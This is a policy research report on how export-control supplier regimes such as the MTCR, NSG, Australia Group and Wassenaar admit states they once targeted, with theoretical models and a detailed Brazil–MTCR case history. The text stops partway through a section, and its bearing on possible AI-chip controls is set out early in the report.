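# When Targets of Export-Control Clubs Become Members: Brazil, China, India and the Prospects for AI Chips

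## The four supplier regimes and how a state gets in

Supplier regimes are informal groups of exporting states that apply common guidelines, and a common list of controlled goods, to their sales of sensitive technology. Four operate today. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) covers nuclear goods, the Australia Group covers chemical and biological goods, and the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) covers rockets, missiles and drones. The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional weapons and a long list of dual-use items, meaning goods or technologies with both civilian and weapons uses. None of the four is based on a treaty. Members implement their agreements through national law, and each makes the final decision on its own exports.

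Some states that once faced these controls as buyers now help run them. Brazil joined the MTCR in 1995, China joined the NSG in 2004, and India joined three of the four regimes between 2016 and 2018. Their histories bear on whether states that cannot now buy the most advanced AI chips might one day join a similar group for computing power.

### Four groups and their occasions

The NSG is the oldest of the four. Its founders first met in London in November 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device, and drew up a "trigger list" of items made especially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plant. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington, recounts that Iraq, though a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), later pursued a secret weapons programme in large part by buying dual-use equipment that no guideline covered.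 In 1992 NSG members added a second list, of dual-use items.

They also adopted the rule on full-scope safeguards. The NPT recognises five nuclear powers, including China, and the rule does not apply to sales to them. Any other state can buy trigger-list goods only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all of its nuclear material. This shut out India, which has nuclear weapons but is not one of the five. Contracts signed before 3 April 1992 are exempt, or "grandfathered". The NSG has 48 members today.

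The Australia Group was formed after United Nations investigators found in early 1984 that Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and had bought at least some of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several countries then imposed their own controls, but these differed from country to country and buyers began to get round them, so Australia proposed a meeting, held in Brussels in June 1985. According to the Australia Group's *History*, 15 countries attended; the group now has 42 member states plus the European Union. It maintains five control lists, which cover items from chemical precursors to plant pathogens. Brockmann (2025) points out in *The Australia Group at 40* that it is the only one of the four regimes that does not include Russia.

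The G7 countries announced the MTCR in April 1987. American officials had worried for a decade about missile programmes in developing countries. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga 1994) lists the events that alarmed them most: a South Korean missile test in 1978, an Iraqi attempt to buy retired rocket stages from Italy in 1979, India's launch of its SLV-3 rocket in 1980, and a German firm's rocket test in Libya in 1981. The MTCR has 35 members, called Partners.

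The Wassenaar Arrangement was the last of the four regimes to form and, unlike the others, grew out of COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western governments kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. COCOM's 17 members dissolved it in March 1994 because an East-West embargo no longer made sense. Wassenaar began work in 1996 with 33 founding members, including Russia, and its *About Us* page now lists 42.

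### From control list to licence

Suppose a German firm has an order for a fermenter, a vessel for growing microbes that can produce vaccines or biological weapons. The firm needs a licence because fermenters are on the Australia Group's list of dual-use biological equipment, which Germany has written into its own law. German officials look at the buyer, the stated use and the risk that the machine will end up somewhere else. If they refuse the licence, they notify the other members. If the buyer then tries a Japanese firm, Japanese officials have the German notice and must consult Germany before granting a licence.

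That last step is the no-undercut rule, which is meant to stop one member from making a sale that another has refused. It is weaker than its name suggests, because Japan has to consult but may then sell anyway. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), the rule applies only where the second sale is "essentially identical" to the refused one, which for equipment means the same or similar specifications and the same consignee. It does not cover refusals under "catch-all" powers, which let officials require a licence for unlisted goods when they suspect a weapons use.

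MTCR members have the same duty to consult each other before they consider exporting a listed item that another member has refused. In the NSG, the duty applies to items on the dual-use list; for trigger-list goods, the safeguards condition already rules out most of the buyers members might compete for.

Wassenaar has a control list and export licensing but lacks a no-undercut rule, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, notes. Instead, members report refusals to one another. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), they report refusals of the most sensitive dual-use items individually, preferably within 30 days and at most within 60, and refusals of other dual-use items as totals twice a year. A member that licenses a sensitive sale that another member refused within the past three years must tell the others on the same timetable,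 but it can do so after issuing the licence. These notices concern only buyers outside the arrangement, so members stop reporting a state's failed purchases to one another once it joins, which is a modest benefit of entry.

The MTCR has no collective enforcement and no procedure for verifying compliance. Members who suspect a breach raise it with each other privately. A 1990 law lets the United States impose sanctions when states outside the MTCR trade in controlled missile goods with one another, and Ozga counted six uses of it by early 1994. China was among the states sanctioned under this law.

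The MTCR also offers the best illustration of a control line, because its line consists of two numbers. Its strictest category, Category I, covers any rocket or drone that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, along with major parts such as engines and guidance sets. Ozga traces the reasoning to a Canadian government release. The weight was chosen because a state new to nuclear weapons would probably build heavy, crude warheads, and the range matched the distances in most regions where such a missile might be fired. Members presume against exporting Category I items for any purpose, including space launch, and may not export the factories that make them. Category II covers less sensitive parts and missiles that reach 300 kilometres with a smaller load, and officials weigh these exports case by case.

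Members could still disagree about whether a missile exceeded the 300-kilometre limit. When Britain and France sold a cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates, they calculated its range at sea level and got less than 300 kilometres. American officials calculated it at altitude and got more than 400. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* fact sheet, members had to standardise the method in 2002. In 2020 the United States decided on its own to treat some slower Category I drones as Category II, partly to sell more of them.

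### Admission

A state that wants to join the NSG first writes to the IAEA's Director General that it will follow the group's guidelines. It then tells the NSG's chair that it wants to take part. The chair informs the members, gives a view of the applicant's merits, and recommends that they either decide by correspondence or discuss the application at the next annual plenary. If every member accepts, the applicant and the members exchange diplomatic notes, and participation begins on a date the chair sets.

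The NSG's written membership criteria are less strict than they look. In 2001 members adopted five "factors to be considered": the ability to supply controlled goods, adherence to the guidelines, a working system of export control law, membership in good standing of the NPT or an equivalent treaty, and general support for non-proliferation. The United States argued in a paper for the 2011 plenary that these are considerations rather than conditions. Balachandran, Kazi and Patil (2016), in *Membership Expansion in the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, agree and add that the requirement that mattered in practice was for some years unwritten. From 1993 members expected any newcomer to have full-scope safeguards. Argentina met that expectation in March 1994 and joined the NSG the following month, a year before it joined the NPT.

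Balachandran and his co-authors were making India's case. They worked at an institute funded by India's defence ministry and published the day before the 2016 plenary where India hoped to be admitted. Still, their best example is documented. China's letter to the IAEA promised to follow the guidelines "once admitted", and the other members accepted this, although the procedure calls for adherence first.

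The Australia Group claims to be stricter. An applicant sends the group's chair a diplomatic note, then a formal application with details of its export laws, which the members examine. According to the group's *Membership* page, a candidate must meet every criterion and "no exceptions or exemptions are made". The criteria include membership of the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, but not of the NPT, which India has never signed. Wassenaar mentions the NPT, but only among the factors that members "take into consideration".

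The MTCR has the least formal process of the four. According to its *Membership* page, members "tend to consider" whether a newcomer would strengthen non-proliferation and whether its export controls work. Teams from four member states visit the applicant's capital. Ozga observed in 1994 that the backing of an influential member helps.

Three of the four regimes also consider whether the applicant makes, exports or ships the goods in question, since a state with nothing to supply has little to offer them. A state that was denied these goods can therefore move closer to eligibility by building the industry that the controls were meant to slow.

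Whatever the criteria, every existing member must agree to admit a new one, so a single government can hold up an applicant for reasons that have little to do with weapons. Italy vetoed India's MTCR application in October 2015, and India joined in June 2016 after what NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* profile calls a "deal" with Italy. Changes to the control lists also require consensus, so existing members have good reason to consider how an applicant might use its veto once admitted. Russia has been using its veto to keep new items off the lists of the MTCR, the NSG and Wassenaar, according to a 2026 backgrounder from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute.

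Membership does not entitle a state to buy anything. MTCR members have affirmed that none of them has a right to another's technology, and their guidelines treat exports to members and outsiders alike. Ozga found, however, that some governments were more willing to license sales to fellow members because they assumed that members shared their concerns.

### Adherents and waivers

A state can also become an adherent, which means it promises to follow a regime's guidelines without joining. Any state may do this, and the MTCR lists Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents. To declare adherence to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines, a state sends the IAEA the same letter that an applicant sends. The NSG says adherence carries "no rights or privileges", and its members do not check whether the state follows the guidelines. China told the United States in 1992 that it would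 observe the MTCR's guidelines, but it has never become a member.

A regime's members can also waive a rule for one state without admitting it. On 6 September 2008 the NSG's members lifted the full-scope safeguards condition for India, which had undertaken to separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and to open the civilian ones to inspection. India could then buy reactors and fuel from NSG members, but it had no vote on the guidelines and took no part in the exchange of information. An adherent also has no say in the rules it accepts, while a member has a say but no right to the goods.

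### Targets and co-option

In this report, a target is a state that regime members named in their controls or refused in practice, even if they did not found the regime against it. Only COCOM had an openly declared adversary. Under its founding text, the Wassenaar Arrangement is not directed against any state, and the other regimes' lists apply to all destinations, but a general rule can still restrict particular states, as the safeguards rule restricted India. Co-option means bringing a target into a regime so that it helps apply the rules it used to be subject to. The term describes the existing members' aim, and only the newcomer's conduct after entry can show whether it applies the rules.

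| State | Regime | Entry | What members had earlier refused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | MTCR | 1995 | Rocket and missile technology; Ozga credits the regime with the cancellation of two Brazilian missile systems |
| China | NSG | 2004 | Nothing under the full-scope safeguards rule, which does not apply to it; the United States had imposed sanctions on it over missile exports |
| India | MTCR | June 2016 | Rocket and missile technology; Ozga credits the regime with delays to India's missile programme |
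| India | Wassenaar Arrangement | December 2017 | Advanced dual-use technology, which India feared the regimes were keeping from it, according to SIPRI |
| India | Australia Group | January 2018 | No particular refusal stands out; the same general fear |

The membership lists of the MTCR and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) give the years for Brazil and China, and *India joins the Australia Group* (2018), a report in the export-control trade journal WorldECR, gives India's dates. Of the five entries, India's into the MTCR best fits the definition of co-option, because India's own rocket launch had helped prompt the regime and it had complained for years that the rules were discriminatory. China's entry fits loosely, because it joined the NSG, the one regime whose central rule had never restricted it. Its applications to the other three stalled over members' doubts about its exports. The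 NSG is the only regime that has kept India out.

### AI chips and compute

AI chips are processors designed for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Compute is the processing capacity available for that work, whether owned or rented. Both are dual-use, because a chip that trains a translation model can also serve a weapons laboratory. Since 2018 the United States has increasingly restricted sales of advanced semiconductors to China. SIPRI gives two motives: to keep American technology out of China's armed forces and to preserve America's technological lead. Members of the four regimes would recognize the first motive. The second is harder to reconcile with controls that are supposed to apply equally to all destinations, and many of the restrictions go beyond the regimes' lists. A compute-supplier regime has so far only been proposed. It would set common guidelines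 for makers of chips and chip-making machines and for sellers of rented compute.

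## Theory: why a club would admit a state it was built to refuse

Refusing to sell works only if the buyer cannot get the goods elsewhere. Suppose every member of a supplier regime refuses to sell rocket engines to some government, but a country outside the regime makes engines nearly as good. The members lose a sale, the buyer still gets engines, and the outsider wins a customer it might have lost in open competition. Members can press the outsider to stop, or admit it and ask it to follow their rules.

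Cartels face the same problem. Firms that agree to hold back supply to keep prices high are vulnerable to any producer outside the agreement, and they often do better by bringing it in. Members of supplier regimes hold goods back for security, or say they do, but their restraint also creates a market for outsiders. Ozga similarly argued in 1994 that, since missile proliferation takes a seller as well as a buyer, the MTCR should aim to include all potential suppliers in some form.

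### Which outsiders members would want

The cartel account does not explain why members admit some capable rivals and refuse others. *Trading privileges for support* (Kruck and Zangl, 2019) partly explains this by treating co-option as a trade. Established powers give a rising power privileges within an institution, such as a seat or a larger vote, in return for its support of the institution. Each side has to gain more than it gives up. Established powers can do so only when something threatens the institution, since otherwise they would be giving up privileges for support they do not need.

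Sometimes a club co-opts the state that threatens it, which Kruck and Zangl call "employing spoilers". Their example is the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks. While China was outside the committee, it applied the standards slowly and in pieces, which weakened them for everyone because its banks were growing so large. China became a member in 2009 and then introduced rules stricter than the new Basel III standards, ahead of schedule. The example is encouraging, but it was an easy case because China had its own reasons to want sound banks and the Basel rules did not require it to turn away customers, as a missile regime would.

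Kruck and Zangl expect co-option when a candidate is "systemically relevant", meaning strong enough to damage the institution on its own, and accepts the institution's basic purpose. The Soviet Union was strong enough to matter to global economic institutions but rejected their purpose, so its inclusion was unlikely. Germany, Japan, India and Brazil accepted the purpose of the UN Security Council but failed to win permanent seats, partly because the Council could function without them. They argue that India met both conditions when the NSG granted it a waiver in 2008. India had nuclear weapons and a fast-growing nuclear industry, led the developing countries that thought the NPT unfair, and supported non-proliferation in principle.

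That last judgement is debatable, because India had built its weapons outside the treaty whose purpose it is supposed to have shared. If India's position counts as agreement, few states would fail the test, and it becomes tempting to infer that a state agreed from the fact that members admitted it. Kruck and Zangl describe their article as mainly theoretical and use their cases as illustrations, so the cases cannot also serve as tests of the theory.

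### The members' sum

The cartel account can be written as an inequality. Members gain by admitting a target when

(number of buyers) × (fall in each buyer's chance of success) × (harm per success) > (cost of giving the target access) + (cost of its veto)

The buyers are states seeking a weapon with the target's help. The fall is the drop in a buyer's chance of success if the target joins instead of staying out. The cost of access covers the intelligence members share with the newcomer and any goods they become more willing to sell it. The cost of the veto covers the list changes and future admissions the newcomer may block.

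In an invented example, three buyers each have a 0.6 chance of success while the target sells to them and a 0.2 chance once it stops. Each success would do 10 units of harm, so the members gain 3 × 0.4 × 10 = 12 from admitting the target. If they lose 5 from its access and 4 from its veto, the total loss is 9, and they should admit it. An outsider with little to sell, whose entry would lower each buyer's chance by only 0.05, would bring a gain of 1.5, so the same losses rule out admitting it.

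However, some states with little to sell do get in. Ozga reports that Ireland and New Zealand said they joined the MTCR partly to avoid becoming transshipment points. The inequality allows for this because the club loses little by admitting a trusted state. If the loss from access and veto together is 1, a gain of 1.5 is enough. We should therefore expect newcomers to be either trusted states that add little or worrying states that add a lot.

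The example also assumes that the target keeps its promise. If members think there is only a three-in-four chance that it will, the expected gain drops from 12 to 9 and admission is no longer worthwhile. The example further assumes that buyers have no other supplier outside the club. If a second outsider could supply the same engines, admitting the first would leave each buyer's chance at 0.6 and the members would gain nothing.

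Members may also be able to accept the target only as an adherent, which would bring the right-hand side of the inequality close to zero. Suppose an adherent's unchecked promise would lower each buyer's chance by 0.15. The members would then gain 4.5, compared with a net gain of 3 from full admission. Members can therefore gain more by accepting a target as an adherent, even when it satisfies the inequality.

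Finally, under the consensus rule each member weighs the gains and losses for itself. A government that sees half as much harm in the buyers' weapons counts a gain of 6 against a loss of 9 and votes no. One of Kruck and Zangl's conditions for co-option concerns such resistance from third parties. They think the governments most likely to object are other candidates that the deal passes over, since these fear losing status. A group led by New Zealand that also included Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland opposed the 2008 waiver for India. A government with a veto can also ask for a concession on an unrelated matter, as Italy's deal over India's MTCR application suggests.

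### The target's sum

The target has a matching calculation. It gains by joining when

(value of access) + (value of status) > (lost sales) + (lost freedom of action)

Ozga's account of why states joined the MTCR partly fills in the left-hand side. Applicants expected easier access to dual-use technology and valued association with a select group of developed states, and some wanted relief from criticism or sanctions. China, Israel and South Africa showed interest only after members began scrutinising their missile activities or imposed sanctions on them. But the expected access was uncertain, since American law at the time still required end-use guarantees for MTCR items from every country except Canada. Ozga also saw it as a weakness that the regime gave targets no specific incentive to give up a missile programme.

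On the right-hand side, some governments stayed out because they saw the MTCR as a way for rich countries to protect their space industries and keep developing countries militarily weak. The political scientist Kahler compared how Brazil, China and India behaved in economic negotiations and security regimes, and concluded that they were moderate reformers that wanted more influence within existing forums and tried to protect their freedom to make their own policy. Such states would value a vote highly and be reluctant to accept rules written by others.

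Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the target values access at 4 and status at 4, and expects to lose 7 in sales and 2 in freedom of action. It would gain 8 and lose 9 by joining, so it stays out, even though the members in the example above would gain by admitting it. This will be a common difficulty, because the sales that make a target worth admitting are also what it gives up by joining.

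The members have a surplus of 3 to bargain with, so they can offer a compromise that grandfathers the target's existing contracts. Suppose this reduces the target's lost sales from 7 to 5. Joining now costs it 7 and brings 8, so it accepts. Because some goods still reach the buyers, their chances fall by 0.35 instead of 0.4, and the members' gain drops to 10.5, which is still more than 9. On this reasoning, we should expect grandfathering whenever the target is already an active seller, even though it may look like a lapse in the rules.

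### Entry terms as a test

The members' decision depends heavily on whether the target will keep its promise. They cannot observe its intentions, but they can set terms that an insincere applicant would not accept. Kydd (2001), in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, applies this idea to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. He starts from a conjecture by Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal that membership conditions become stricter when members are unsure what an applicant wants. The candidates had to meet standards, including democratic government and civilian control of the armed forces, that only states committed to cooperation would be willing to meet.

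The test works only if the terms burden an insincere applicant more than a sincere one. Suppose membership is worth 6 to any applicant, and the terms impose a burden of 4 on a state that intends to stop selling and 8 on a state that plans to keep selling in secret. Only the first will apply. If the burdens are 1 and 3, both apply and members cannot tell which is sincere. If they are 7 and 12, neither applies. Inspection of factories and export records is a good test because it burdens a dishonest exporter far more than an honest one. A promise to follow the guidelines after entry, such as the one China gave the IAEA, burdens both about equally when they make it.

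NATO was in a strong position to set terms because its applicants badly wanted its protection. A supplier regime lacks that leverage over a capable exporter, which can keep selling while it waits for a better offer. The more damage its sales do, the more members will be inclined to relax the terms. The cartel account therefore favors easier terms for the most dangerous outsider, while the screening account implies that members most need to test that state, even though it is also best able to refuse. The terms that Brazil, China and India received should show which consideration prevailed.

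Kydd also describes how NATO built trust with the states it admitted but damaged trust with Russia, which it left out. A state that a supplier regime passes over may likewise decide that the regime is directed against it, and see less reason to restrict its own exports.

### Starting small

Members also have to choose when to admit others. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1998) observes that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to include. Its rational-choice argument for starting small is that a small group of committed states can agree on deeper rules than a large mixed group, and can then admit others under those rules.

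An invented example shows how this might work under a consensus rule. On a scale from 0 to 10, five states want export controls with a strictness of 9, 8, 7, 4 and 2. If all five draft the rules together and none will agree to anything stricter than it likes, the result is 2. If the first three begin alone, the result is 7. The fourth state may later accept 7 as a condition of joining, because it wants what an established group can offer. Once inside, it would like to loosen the rules to 4, but the other three can refuse, and they do.

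The consensus rule thus protects existing rules from the newcomer but does not help the club adopt new ones. All four states must agree to add a new technology to the control list, so the fourth can block the addition. The list stays strict about old goods but gradually ceases to cover the goods that matter most. Russia's present use of its veto, as SIPRI describes it, has this effect. However, late admission cannot explain Russia's use of its veto in the NSG or Wassenaar, because Moscow helped to found both.

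Gilligan (2004) argues that wide membership conflicts with deep rules only under certain conditions, chiefly when all members must adopt the same policy. He also points out that some agreements started wide. The International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89 percent of the world's market economies, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol accounted for 82 percent of world consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals when it came into force. Supplier regimes meet Gilligan's condition only in part, because their members share one control list but each decides on its own licences. If he is right, a difficult newcomer should do more harm to the list than to other members' licensing.

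*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a conference paper on the world trade system, examines how a regime can become less effective as it grows. It uses the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), partly because their effect on trade is measurable and partly because both work by consensus. The estimated effect was largest when they had the fewest members and later shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. This fits the theory, though the decline may be partly because later members differed from the founders in wealth and in what they traded. No comparable measure exists for supplier regimes, because they succeed when weapons are not built.

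### What the newcomer does with its seat

Philip Selznick, an American sociologist, gave the classic account of co-option in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). He studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency that won over local farming interests by giving them a part in its decisions. This brought the agency support but also let those interests influence what it did. Fifty years later, in a talk reprinted in *On Sustaining Research Agendas* (Hirsch, Baol and Lancaster, 2015), Selznick was still warning against letting co-option compromise too many of an organisation's positive goals.

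Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl (2024), in *The Cooptation Dilemma*, turn this into a sequence of events among states. A leading power sets up an exclusive institution that it can control. Excluded states attack the institution, and the leading power admits the strongest of them to quiet the attacks. It loses some control with each admission, and eventually it puts its effort into a new and smaller club. They trace this sequence in America's growing hostility to the WTO. An episode from Kruck and Zangl's earlier article shows how soon the loss of control can begin. The United States brought China into the WTO's core negotiating group in the hope that China would restrain India and Brazil, but China did not.

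Other causes could have turned American governments against the WTO, including domestic politics and the country's declining share of economic power. Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues reply that these explanations are compatible with theirs and may form part of it. That is reasonable, but it makes their theory hard to refute using the WTO case alone. A supplier regime would be a useful second case, since its founders also face excluded states and lose control each time a new member gains a veto.

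*The Outsiders*, an essay on American policy toward China and Russia, is more pessimistic about membership. It argues that integration into international institutions has not historically restrained states that wanted to overturn the existing order, and has helped them find allies and gain leverage over trading partners. It nevertheless rejects the conclusion that integration failed completely. Rivalry does not rule out attempts at integration, either. *Cooptation in great power rivalries* argues that today's rivals depend on one another enough that they trade privileges for support across their blocs as well as within them.

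### Predictions to check against the cases

None of these theories provides the numbers. Nobody can observe how much admitting the target lowers a buyer's chance of success, because that requires a comparison with a world in which the target stayed out. Members' own estimates would help, but the MTCR, for one, keeps its meeting records confidential because members share intelligence there. A single admission may also fit several theories. Good behaviour after entry is the hardest thing to interpret, because membership may have changed the state, or the members may have chosen a state that had already changed. Separating the two requires a comparison with states that stayed outside, and statistical work on admission to international clubs can help with this.

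The theories do disagree about things that one can look up:

- On the cartel account, members court a distrusted state when it becomes able to supply what they withhold, whether or not its record has improved. They show little interest in a distrusted state that has nothing to sell.
- If members use entry terms as a test, the newcomer makes costly changes before admission, and the states they doubt most face the strictest terms. If they mainly want to stop a rival's sales, the strongest exporters get the easiest terms, including grandfathering.
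- After a successful test, the newcomer's exports change little on entry, because the change came earlier. On the cartel account they change at or after entry, and buyers lose a supplier.
- If starting small works as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom expect, newcomers accept the existing rules and those rules survive. Under a consensus rule, any trouble should come over additions to the list.
- If Selznick's warning applies, the newcomer uses its seat to shape the rules in its own favour, and the founders start to place their most important controls outside the regime.

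## Case history: Brazil and the Missile Technology Control Regime

Brazil began building research rockets in the 1960s with American help. These Sonda rockets carried instruments into the upper atmosphere and fell back to earth. In 1979 the military government set a larger goal, the Complete Brazilian Space Mission. Brazil would build its own satellites, a rocket called the VLS to put them into orbit, and a launch site at Alcântara, about 250 kilometres south of the equator.

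*Brazil's Accession to the MTCR* (Bowen, 1996) explains why outsiders doubted that the programme was civilian. The chief of staff of the armed forces chaired the commission that ran it, and an air force technical centre developed the VLS. In the mid-1980s two arms firms, Avibras and Orbita, began developing ballistic missiles from Sonda technology. Brazil also had a secret nuclear weapons programme. Speier's *A Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty for Missiles?* cites 1983 Brazilian press reports that the VLS would give the country a way to deliver a nuclear warhead. Military officials denied any warlike intention in a 1995 Los Angeles Times report, *Brazil's Dream of Space Power Draws Near*, and said that developed countries wanted to corner the space market.

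Brazil also sold weapons to countries at war. *The Brazilian Export Control System* (Zaborsky 2003) ranks it 11th among the world's arms exporters from 1985 to 1989, when about 40 percent of its arms transfers went to Iraq. Avibras sold Iraq an estimated 66 launchers for its Astros II artillery rockets, which also drew on Sonda technology. Bowen cites more alarming reports, mostly from newspapers, that Brazilian engineers helped Iraq extend the range of its Scud missiles and that Libya offered a $2 billion arms package in return for help with missile development.

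### What denial did to the launcher

In 1989 the French company Arianespace, hoping to win a contract to launch two Brazilian satellites, offered Brazil its Viking rocket engines and the means to manufacture them. American officials objected that Brazil had a history of turning civilian rockets into military ones, and persuaded the French government not to approve the deal.

The VLS's designers had planned to buy many parts abroad, chiefly in France and the United States, because making everything at home would have taken too many of Brazil's few engineers. By August 1990 that plan had failed. Brazilian officials wrote in a confidential message that since 1987 MTCR members had embargoed materials and technology, and that Washington had blocked Brazil's attempts to buy parts and advice (*Cable from Brazilian Foreign Ministry to Embassy in Washington*, 1990, Wilson Center Digital Archive).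 Air force engineers had to design their own steering components, control systems and motor materials. The completion date slipped from 1989 to the end of 1993 at the earliest.

Budget cuts had also delayed the programme, and the message helps to separate their effect from the embargo's. By 1990 engineers were already assembling and testing Brazil's first satellite, which had faced the cuts but not the embargo. The VLS, which had faced both, was at least three years from completion. This suggests that the embargo did real damage, although a satellite weighing less than 115 kilograms is much easier to build than a rocket that can reach orbit, and the officials had some interest in blaming foreigners. Brazil decided to look for a foreign rocket to launch the satellite and asked the bidders to offer guidance systems and an onboard computer for the VLS as well.

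In June 1992 the US Commerce Department published a list of missile projects of concern. American exporters now needed a licence even for otherwise uncontrolled goods if they knew the goods would be used in missile work in a listed place. *Cable from Brazilian Embassy in Washington to Foreign Ministry* (1992), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, describes an advance text of the list. The Brazilian entries were two Sonda rockets, the SS-300 and SS-1000 missiles from Avibras, Orbita's MB/EE series and the VLS. China and India were also on the list. According to a note in the text, Brazil stood out for its "positive developments", such as accepting international inspection of its nuclear facilities, but American policy still did not permit exports for any Brazilian missile or space launcher.

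By then the VLS's main weakness was guidance. A Pentagon study that year found the rocket weakest in inertial navigation, which lets a rocket track its own position, and in vehicle control. Colonel Thiago Ribeiro, who managed the VLS, later admitted to a Brazilian newspaper that his team had bought parts on the black market. Furniss reported in Flight International that Ribeiro named Russia, France, Italy and Germany as sources and said some parts had come from the United States "despite the embargo". Ribeiro also claimed that Brazil had mastered guidance. Bowen doubts this because technical problems delayed the first launch until 1997 and Brazil still lacked the technology to complete the guidance system.

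The embargo therefore slowed the launcher's development but did not stop it. It also led Brazil to build its own expertise and to buy through channels that no government supervised, neither of which served the members' purpose.

### Four years of steps

An MTCR team visited Brazil in April 1992, and the following month Reginald Bartholomew, a senior State Department official, led an American mission to Brasília. Brazil's foreign ministry called the talks with Bartholomew highly positive but thought the space programme would be the most delicate point (*Cable from Brazilian Foreign Ministry to Embassy in Washington*, 1992, Wilson Center Digital Archive). It wanted the new understanding to produce "specific benefits" for Brazil. Supercomputers were on the agenda, so the two governments were already bargaining over computing power.

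Brazil's side of the exchange depended on its Congress, which took three years to pass an export control bill that President Collor's government introduced in 1992. Collor lost office through impeachment in the meantime. In April 1993 Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, told Brazilian diplomats that the delay made Brazil look uninterested, and compared Brazil unfavourably with Argentina. He also tried to dissuade them from building a launcher, arguing that it would never pay. The diplomats replied that the programme was a long-term commitment with full public support. According to *Cable from Brazilian Ambassador Ricupero to the Brazilian Foreign Ministry* (1993), Einhorn said that joining the MTCR and creating a civilian space agency would be welcome but "did not warrant access to the technology of launchers".

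Other Americans were more encouraging. The aerospace company Lockheed hoped to launch American satellites on Russian rockets from Alcântara. In *Cable Ambassador Ricupero to the Brazilian Foreign Ministry*, Ricupero (1993) passed on a report that a State Department officer had told Lockheed's representatives that such projects would go more smoothly if Brazil observed the MTCR's rules.

Until September 1993, the United States in practice expected MTCR applicants to end every programme the regime targeted, which helped persuade Argentina to dismantle its Condor missile. That month, the Clinton administration began requiring applicants to give up only "offensive ballistic missiles". The United States would still not support space launchers in countries outside the regime, but it would consider exports to members' peaceful launcher programmes case by case.

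Brazil then acted fairly quickly. In February 1994 it replaced the military-led commission with the civilian Brazilian Space Agency and promised to follow the MTCR's guidelines, which made it an adherent. NASA launched 33 research rockets from Alcântara that year, according to FlightGlobal. In December the Brazilian government announced that it would begin controlling missile-related exports while Congress considered the bill.

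The change to civilian control was incomplete. An air force colonel still ran Alcântara at the end of 1995, and in 2003 an air force general headed the VLS programme, which the air force and the space agency ran jointly.

In May 1995 the Clinton administration concluded that Russia had transferred advanced missile technology to Brazil. American law required sanctions against those involved, but the administration waived them. Bowen explains the waiver as part of an effort to bring Brazil into the MTCR. The waiver also helped Russia. According to a chronology on Iran Watch, a website that tracks weapons proliferation, Washington had opposed full Russian membership because of Russia's missile exports to several countries, but agreed to support it in June 1995.

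President Fernando Henrique Cardoso announced in August that Brazil no longer possessed long-range missiles for weapons of mass destruction, and would not make, import or export them. The Senate passed the export control bill on 5 October, and it became law on 10 October, the day the MTCR's annual plenary opened in Bonn. The law allowed fines of up to twice the value of an illegal sale and prison terms of one to four years. The members voted to admit Brazil on 11 October, and Zaborsky dates its formal entry to 27 October. Russia and South Africa also attended a plenary for the first time that year (MTCR, 1995).

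### What each side gave up

The regime's members required Brazil to have ended Avibras's SS missile programme. Bowen does not mention Orbita's MB/EE missiles in describing that condition, but Cardoso's pledge covered their longer-range versions, and Zaborsky writes that Brazil closed down its entire ballistic missile programme.

| Project | Reported capability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SS-300, SS-600 and SS-1000 missiles | Up to 1,000 kg over 300 to 1,000 km | Ended, as a condition of entry |
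| MB/EE missiles | Up to 500 kg over 150 to 1,000 km | Ended with the rest of the ballistic missile programme |
| Astros II artillery rockets | Ranges up to about 60 km | Kept, and still on sale in 2001 |
| VLS launcher | About 200 kg into low orbit | Kept |

These terms were less demanding than they look. Zaborsky dates Brazil's decision to scrap its ballistic missiles to the early 1990s, so the members were largely asking it to confirm a choice it had already made, which was a weak test of its sincerity. The export control law was a better test because it exposed Brazilian firms to penalties and took real political effort to pass.

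Speier, who opposed the Clinton policy, thought Brazil should have had to give up its launcher as well. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can also carry a warhead to a distant target, and launchers and missiles use the same engines, guidance and factories. According to Speier, the governments that drafted the MTCR spent a year and a half on this question before deciding to restrict both equally. He attributed the change in policy to a strong "Brazil lobby" in the US government, and noted that Argentina had just given up its Condor missile under the old policy and that South Africa was dismantling its own launcher.

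His technical point is sound, and his claim that the new policy favoured Brazil is hard to dispute, whatever one thinks of the lobby. But the policy changed only the conditions of entry and left the MTCR's presumption against launcher exports in place. Brazil could therefore bring the VLS into the regime, but no one had promised to supply the missing parts.

Members could also tolerate a weak launcher more easily. Brazil needed foreign guidance technology, so they could still influence the programme after Brazil joined by granting or refusing licences. They would have had less control if the launcher had been finished.

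### What the launcher got

Brazilian officials expected to benefit considerably from joining the MTCR. Ronaldo Sardenberg, the strategic affairs secretary, had said membership would make German help with the VLS possible, and Bowen identified British and French firms that might supply guidance technology.

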